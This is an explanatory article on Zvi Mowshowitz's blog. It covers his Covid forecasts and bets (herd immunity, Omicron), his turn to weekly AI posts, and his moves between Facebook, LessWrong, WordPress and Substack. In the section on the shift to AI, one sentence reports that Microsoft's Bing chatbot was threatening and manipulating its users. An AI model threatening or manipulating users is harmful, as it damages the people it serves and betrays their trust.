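Mowshowitz's worst error was about herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak shrinks. If everyone mixes equally and each case infects four others, 75% of the population must be immune, since 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Mowshowitz thought the true figure was probably closer to 25% in most places, because the people who meet the most others catch the virus first. If a tenth of people have ten times as many contacts as everyone else, nearly 90% of that tenth will have had the virus by the time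 a fifth of the remaining people have. Only 27% of the population is then immune, but each case infects on average over 80% fewer people than at the start.

The argument is sound, but the herd immunity threshold depends on how much people differ and on whether the same people keep having the most contacts. One reader objected that models could produce almost any threshold, and that real epidemics were a better guide. In the second wave of the 1968 flu, each case infected about 2.5 others, so the threshold would be 60% if everyone mixed equally. Surveys found that 60% to 70% of people had been infected. In New York City, a fifth of people had Covid antibodies by April 2020, and the city had another wave the following winter.

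He was also too quick to dismiss the effects of reopening. He wrote that Georgia and Texas had reopened without a spike because people were being careful anyway. Both states had a spike that summer, and a reader asked him to correct the post.

Other critics objected to the politics. In one section, Mowshowitz called most governments "lying liars" with no ability to plan, though in April he had assumed that almost nobody was making up numbers. Sherrinford, a LessWrong reader, worried that the site's moderators had promoted a post that made such claims without evidence. Mowshowitz replied that he was bothered too, both that he could produce useful Covid content and that the statements seemed appropriate. When a European reader said that things were better there, he answered that some countries had done a "non-insane job", but that even these had not minimised harm and been honest with the public.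 The critics had the better case on planning, since governments helped to pay for the vaccines that began reaching people that December.

In *Omicron*, his update about a year and a half later, Mowshowitz wrote that the basic principles of the post mostly still stood. That is fair for its advice on everyday risks, but not for what it said about herd immunity.

### "Omicron Variant Post #1"

When South African scientists reported a new variant in late November 2021, Mowshowitz rushed out a post while governments were still announcing travel bans. He had reason to be careful, because about a year earlier, in "We're F***ed, It's Over", he had given a 70% chance that the Alpha variant would cause a large wave between March and May. It didn't, and he later decided that 45% would have been a better forecast.

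Some early estimates had Omicron spreading 500% faster than Delta, the variant it was competing with. If each Delta case was infecting one other person, each Omicron case would infect six. Eleven rounds of sixfold growth turn one case into about 360 million, more than the population of the United States, and at four days a round they take 44 days. Mowshowitz gave the answer as about 50. He didn't believe the 500%, because new variants often seem to spread faster at first than they do later, and offered these probabilities instead:

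| Forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omicron displaces Delta | 70% | Yes |
| It spreads at least twice as well as Delta in practice | 30% | Probably |
| It substantially weakens existing immunity | 50% | Yes |
| It is substantially more virulent | 25% | No |
| Immune people lose their protection against severe disease | 5% | No |
| Drugs such as Paxlovid work less well | 5% | No |
| American hospitals are overwhelmed, with large new lockdowns | 20% | Hospitals were strained, but no large lockdowns followed |

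Evidence on immunity came quickly. In *Omicron Post #8*, Mowshowitz discussed an English study that found much faster spread and frequent reinfection. In *Omicron*, he wrote that three vaccine doses protected less against infection than vaccines had with Delta, but still mostly prevented severe illness. Severity took longer to judge. The English study found no evidence that Omicron was milder, but by 30 December a doctor's blog at the *New England Journal of Medicine* was reporting less severe illness in *Omicron and Reduced Severity of COVID-19* (2021). Mowshowitz noted in his last weekly post that some of the difference may have come from the patients' immunity.

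Critics disagreed about whether Mowshowitz's 70% estimate was too high or too low. One thought it was too high, because variants such as Gamma and Lambda had taken over whole countries without taking over the world. This critic offered to bet $100 against Mowshowitz's $200 that Omicron would not make up most American samples by March. If Mowshowitz had fully trusted his estimate, he would have expected to gain $10 on average. He said the deadline made it too close and offered even odds instead, but the critic's own estimate was 50%, so he had no reason to accept. Omicron became the dominant variant in the United States well before March.

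Another reader thought, correctly, that Mowshowitz was underestimating the threat to immunity. Omicron had about 30 mutations in its spike, the part of the virus that the vaccines target, and researchers had already built a spike with just 20 mutations, which escaped almost all the antibodies they tried.

A third picked out Mowshowitz's remark that he had known in his gut what was coming when the World Health Organization advised against travel bans, and asked whether he would have relaxed if it had recommended them. If he wouldn't have, the advice wasn't evidence of anything. This was a good question to ask Mowshowitz, who had written so much about updating on evidence.

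In December 2021 Mowshowitz made a bolder forecast, giving a 70% chance that Omicron would sweep through the country by March and more or less end the pandemic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave it 50% because similar predictions had kept failing. Karnofsky explained in *Bet with Zvi about Omicron* that he would pay $40 if at least 75% of American cases from January 2022 to February 2023 came in the first two months, and Mowshowitz would pay $60 otherwise. Karnofsky called the bet "completely insane" for him to make, since Mowshowitz knew far more about Covid and worked with betting markets. By the official count only about half of the cases came in those two months, so Karnofsky had the winning side. Mowshowitz had again expected immunity to end the pandemic too soon.

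### The readers

The Covid posts brought Mowshowitz readers who had no interest in Magic or moral mazes. One subscriber who arrived in the early months liked that he tried to understand the situation instead of pushing an agenda. On LessWrong, "My Current Model" drew 74 comments. *Covid 11/5* (2020), an ordinary weekly post, drew 16, though the posts before and after it drew 49 and 64.

The posts changed how some readers behaved. Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, stopped washing his packages after reading "My Current Model", and he and his housemates stopped avoiding people on the street. When the series ended, one reader wrote under *Covid 2/23/23* that it had been "practically my only source of 'news'". These comments come from people who had followed the series for three years, so they show how much it meant to loyal readers but not how many people read it.

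### From Covid to AI

Mowshowitz had long planned to stop the Covid posts when he ran out of material, but he complained in *Covid 2/2/23* that he still had plenty every week. Two weeks later, he wrote in *Covid 2/16/23* that all his open tabs were about Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was threatening and manipulating its users. He had half-joked that he would have to switch to weekly AI posts, and everyone who replied had taken him seriously and liked the idea.

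The first numbered post, *AI #1*, appeared within days. The last weekly Covid post followed on 23 February 2023. There, Mowshowitz said he would stop looking for Covid news and write about Covid again only if something seemed worth a post.

*AI #1* kept much of the format of the Covid posts. It covers a week's events under short headings, quotes other people's posts and articles at length with Mowshowitz's comments in between, and has a section for other news. He again calls himself an amateur and says he has had little time to get corrections from experts. He dropped the weekly table of forecasts and results.

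## Where the blog was published: WordPress, LessWrong and Substack

When *AI #1* appeared in 2023, Mowshowitz was publishing on WordPress, where the blog began, as well as on LessWrong and the newsletter platform Substack. He had held strong opinions about where people should write online since at least April 2017, when he published a set of posts called "Against Facebook".

### Against Facebook

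At the time, much of the rationalist community's conversation took place on Facebook. Mowshowitz thought the site was out to get its users, an idea he expanded into an essay that September. In the last of the Facebook posts, he described how good communication would work. People should have few places to check and be able to tell at once whether anything is new. They should see everything they want to see, know they have seen it, and lose nothing by leaving it until next week. Sender and recipient should both know which messages the recipient is responsible for having read. Anything of lasting use should go where others can find it and build on it.

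Facebook failed on every count. Its software chose which posts to show, so readers could never be sure they had seen a friend's news, while the friend assumed they had. Mowshowitz had told people several times that he never looked at Facebook, but some still expected him to know what was on it. Twitter, which he described as strictly chronological, barely passed, because readers could scroll back to where they had stopped.

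He recommended RSS, a format for announcing new posts, to everyone. A website keeps a small file, called a feed, that lists its latest posts with their dates, links and often their full text. An RSS reader is a program that downloads the feeds of all the sites a person follows and shows her the new posts. If she follows thirty blogs that each publish once a month, checking them all daily would take about 900 visits a month to find thirty posts. With RSS she can find them all in one program, and no company decides which ones she gets.

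Mowshowitz wanted people to use blogs for anything public that would still matter in a week. For reaching a particular person, he preferred email, which "wins all ties". He held recipients responsible for looking at their email within a reasonable time and senders responsible for making sure it arrived. He thought people should limit Facebook to events, contact details, private messages and the few groups they couldn't avoid. Bloggers could also post links to their own work there, but he thought they should feel bad about it. He suggested WordPress to anyone without a blog, saying it had "been great" for him.

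In *On Social Spaces* (2017), a blogger who knew Mowshowitz agreed that Facebook was evil and consumed people's time, but denied that a blog and a public Twitter account could replace it. The blogger found starting a blog frightening because a post seems to need an important thought. The reply had begun as a Facebook comment, and the blogger probably would not have written it otherwise. Tweets can be less substantial, but they are public and easy to search, and people sometimes want to talk without an uncle reading their words ten minutes later or a stranger finding them in ten years. Commenting on Facebook felt more like talking at a party, and it had strengthened several of the blogger's friendships.

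The blogger also had experience moving friends to new platforms. An attempt to move rationalists from Tumblr to the social network Diaspora failed because it was buggy and lacked features they liked. A party chat of twenty or thirty people on the messaging app Signal went worse. Everyone got a notification whenever anyone changed devices, and people who tried to leave kept receiving messages until they deleted the app. But the blogger's close friends moved happily to Telegram, at first for the stickers and then because it worked well. The blogger concluded that people will switch if the new place is better, but will soon drift back if it isn't.

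Mowshowitz answered in the comments that this was exactly the kind of argument he hoped to get. He conceded that Facebook might still be "the only game in town" for casual, private talk. But he didn't believe Facebook was private, since a post that goes to hundreds of people is more or less public. The blogger replied that a shorter friends list solved much of this problem.

The blogger was right about casual talk, since Mowshowitz's tests mostly concern getting information to people, which friends at a party usually aren't trying to do. Mowshowitz had the better case on writing that should last. Anyone can still read their exchange because it took place on a blog, but a stranger would struggle to find the Facebook comment that started it.

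### Crossposting to LessWrong

In the same post, Mowshowitz told people to put their long pieces on community blogs where they fitted, and offered to share his own elsewhere if readers asked. He decided case by case whether to crosspost until that autumn, when he began doing it regularly after LessWrong reopened on new software in September 2017. "Slack" and other essays from those months appeared on both his blog and LessWrong, as did his later Covid posts.

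LessWrong could copy posts through the same feeds that Mowshowitz had been recommending to readers. When a blogger asked how this worked in *Can I automatically cross-post to LW via RSS*, Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, explained that staff had to switch it on for each author because an open system would invite abuse. Once they did, LessWrong published each new post from the blog's feed under the author's name. Most authors chose to have only some posts copied, which they marked with a particular tag. The blog produced a separate feed for that tag, and LessWrong read only that feed.

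Importing a post to LessWrong could introduce errors that weren't in the original. *All of Zvi's Comments + Replies*, the running list of Mowshowitz's comments on LessWrong, includes an exchange about a post that had apparently lost its paragraph breaks, though Mowshowitz could see plenty of them. A LessWrong developer suspected that the import had caused the problem, and guessed that Mowshowitz had unknowingly fixed it by pressing a "Resync RSS" button to bring over some other correction.

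Crossposting gave each post a second comment section. Someone who read only the WordPress comments could miss a good objection on LessWrong, and Mowshowitz had another place to check, although he wanted everyone to have fewer. Crossposting also brought him readers who argued at length. LessWrong users vote on posts and comments, so a useful reply can rise above the rest, and Mowshowitz sometimes voted to help this happen.

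The votes also suggest what this audience wanted from him. Two of his highest-scoring posts of 2021 got 197 and 193 points. One analysed a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI, and the other was an account, about an hour long, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants to projects that many LessWrong readers care about. Neither was about Covid, though he wrote about it every week that year. Two posts are thin evidence, but a community would naturally vote for posts about its own concerns.

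### The WordPress editor

Mowshowitz used WordPress.com, a commercial service that runs the WordPress software for its customers. The software is free, and anyone can install it on a rented server instead. Customers on WordPress.com's cheaper plans couldn't install plugins, the add-ons that change how the software behaves.

For years, people wrote WordPress posts in an editor that resembled a simple word processor. The company then developed a replacement in which every paragraph, heading and picture is a separate block. Its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, had promised to support the old editor for "many years to come", according to *WordPress retires classic editor* (2020), a post on the blog BookerTalk. But in May 2020 WordPress.com announced that it would retire its old editor on 1 June. It later postponed this and began moving accounts in stages on 11 August.

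Mowshowitz was furious when WordPress changed the editor on his account. On LessWrong, where he posts as Zvi, he complained that it had replaced a working editor with a broken one. The new editor had already lost a post, and he kept getting messages that he lacked permissions. He could find no free way to switch back. If he paid for the Business plan, he might be able to restore the old editor with a plugin, but he didn't know whether that would work, and he called the price "ransom money".

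He objected on principle, saying he would hesitate even if the amount were trivial. Suppose a company removes a feature from 1,000 customers and charges $300 a year to restore it. If fifty pay, it earns $15,000 and has a reason to do it again. If nobody pays, it gets only complaints. Paying might save each customer time worth far more than $300, so refusing makes sense only as a policy for people who expect to face such demands repeatedly.

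The argument is weaker if the company didn't remove the feature in order to sell it back. WordPress.com had a more ordinary motive, which was to stop maintaining two editors, and it offered a free substitute. In *The Classic Editing Experience is Moving, Not Leaving* (2020), it told customers that they could write a post in a single "Classic block", with much the same interface as before. But the Classic block sits inside the new editor, so it would have been little help to someone whose posts were disappearing. Mowshowitz allowed that paying might be mostly all right if the service was otherwise good, since he had got a lot of value from it.

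Because he had crossposted the complaint, it reached people who could help. The LessWrong team already ran a hosting account for Slate Star Codex, Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias and other sites. The team was using eleven places on the account and thought it had thirty, so adding another blog would probably cost nothing. It expected the move to go smoothly, and knew the old editor would work because some of its other sites had it.

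Readers suggested other ways out:

- One had set up his own WordPress site that July. He had paid $95 for three years of hosting, plus $18 a year for the domain name after the first year, which makes $131 in all. He put the work at no more than six hours, including writing his first post.
- Another offered space on a system he had written himself, and promised never to add a new editor that didn't work. Someone who tried one of the blogs it hosted found that the page took sixteen seconds to load, every time.
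- A third recommended MarsEdit, a $50 program for writing WordPress posts without opening WordPress. It runs only on Apple computers, and Mowshowitz had Windows.

When someone asked whether the new editor might just have bugs that the company would fix, Mowshowitz replied, "It's fundamentally terrible and I don't see that changing." He had at least five alternatives, but he then kept the blog where it was and wrote his posts in Google Docs.

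In *I Started a Sports and Gambling Substack*, Mowshowitz announced a separate newsletter with ratings of baseball teams and predictions for the next day's games. He wanted to keep gambling talk away from readers who had come for rationality. He also wanted to try Substack's software as a possible new home for the main blog, and the newsletter was an easy way to do that.

### "Substack Ho?"

Substack emails a writer's posts to subscribers and also publishes them on the web. Writers can charge for subscriptions, and the company keeps 10% of what readers pay. In January 2021 Scott Alexander reopened his blog there as Astral Codex Ten. Readers were already discussing that move when a Substack representative approached Mowshowitz and suggested that he switch too. A week later Mowshowitz asked for advice in a post called "Substack Ho?"

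He still found the WordPress editor "effectively unusable", and had lately been writing in LessWrong's editor instead. His replies to readers suggest that Substack also appealed to him because it helped people discover new writers, and because many people had already given it their card details and could start paying with little effort. Readers raised drawbacks with him, including moving his old posts, little control over the site's appearance, poor statistics about readers, limited control over the excerpts shown with posts, and dependence on a company whose software he couldn't take with him. He also worried about censorship.

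The most persuasive case for an alternative came from a reader called Raymond, who began by declaring a "massive conflict of interest". He was paid to help people use Ghost, an open-source publishing system, and he liked the people who made it. Ghost's staff would move old posts for customers on an annual plan. Authors could redesign everything, and they could run the software on their own server if the company let them down. But Ghost had nothing like Substack's discovery features, and comments and detailed statistics needed add-ons. Mowshowitz had first warned that Ghost faced "an uphill battle". After talking with Raymond he was seriously considering it, and he upvoted Raymond's comment so that more people would see it and disagree if they had reason to.

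The choice depended partly on cost. Ghost charges a fee that rises with the number of subscribers, while Substack takes 10% of what readers pay. Suppose Ghost costs a blog $100 a month and each paying reader pays $10 a month. Substack is cheaper with fewer than 100 paying readers. With 300, Substack takes $300 a month, so Ghost saves the author $200. But 23 extra paying readers on Substack, at $9 each after its cut, would more than make up the difference. The decision therefore depends largely on how many readers Substack brings in. Mowshowitz expected Ghost to be cheaper at his size, but he didn't know how much revenue he would lose by choosing it, and asked whether anyone had an estimate.

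Others argued that Mowshowitz should stay with WordPress and host the blog himself. A reader who had done this said it wasn't very hard, though security was a real problem. Mowshowitz was also talking to somebody from WordPress, and began to suspect that it might be good enough if he understood it better. He added that features he never used wouldn't help him.

The worry about censorship surprised one reader, who had seen Substack's public commitment to leaving writers alone. Another commenter thought Substack's visibility mattered more than its promise. In this commenter's view, WordPress is boring and nobody blames it for what people publish with it, whereas Substack seeks attention and puts its brand on every newsletter. It would therefore attract controversy and then pressure, and companies under pressure usually give in. The risk mattered to someone writing about Covid in 2021, when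 the big social networks were taking down posts on the subject.

The pressure the commenter predicted came in late 2023, when critics demanded that Substack remove newsletters by Nazis. The company refused, then removed several in January 2024 for inciting violence but kept its general policy. Platformer, a well-known technology newsletter, left for Ghost. The dispute did not involve the kind of writing Mowshowitz publishes.

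Most of the early advice favoured Substack, and Mowshowitz was inclined to take it. He noted that there was no contract, so he could open a Substack and abandon it if it turned out to be a horrible mistake. He had opened it by February 2022, when Marginal Revolution's *TheZvi on Long Covid* (2022) linked to a post there. Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes the blog, recommended it and praised Mowshowitz's ability to reason across several fields. In 2017 Mowshowitz had written that using Twitter well could get Cowen's attention.

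Mowshowitz never closed the WordPress site. Its old posts and comments stayed in place, and readers who disliked Substack didn't have to use it. This made the decision to publish on Substack much less risky. A commenter advising another blogger later cited him as proof that a writer can have Substack's benefits and still post elsewhere.

### The arrangement in 2026

The Substack version of the blog is now the primary one. Mowshowitz still posts on WordPress, and readers can comment on either site. LessWrong carries full copies, as he reminded its readers in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023). A podcast that uses software to read LessWrong posts aloud also released an audio version of that post. By mid-2026, Mowshowitz had 1,146 issues on Substack and hundreds of paying subscribers.

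Those subscribers get nothing extra. Every post is free, and Mowshowitz asks people not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford it. He has considered a subscriber-only comment thread but has no plans to open one. He says the money motivates him, helps him justify the time he spends writing, and gives him a budget that could pay for help. He also sells his time at $1,000 an hour, with a two-hour minimum, and charges half that rate for work on games and for non-commercial projects he approves of.

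Mowshowitz writes quickly and often corrects a post after sending it, but he can't correct the copy that email subscribers have already received. He advises readers who want the most accurate version to click through to the website. Other sites may reprint his posts for free if they name him and link to the original, but a site that normally pays guest authors has to pay him too.
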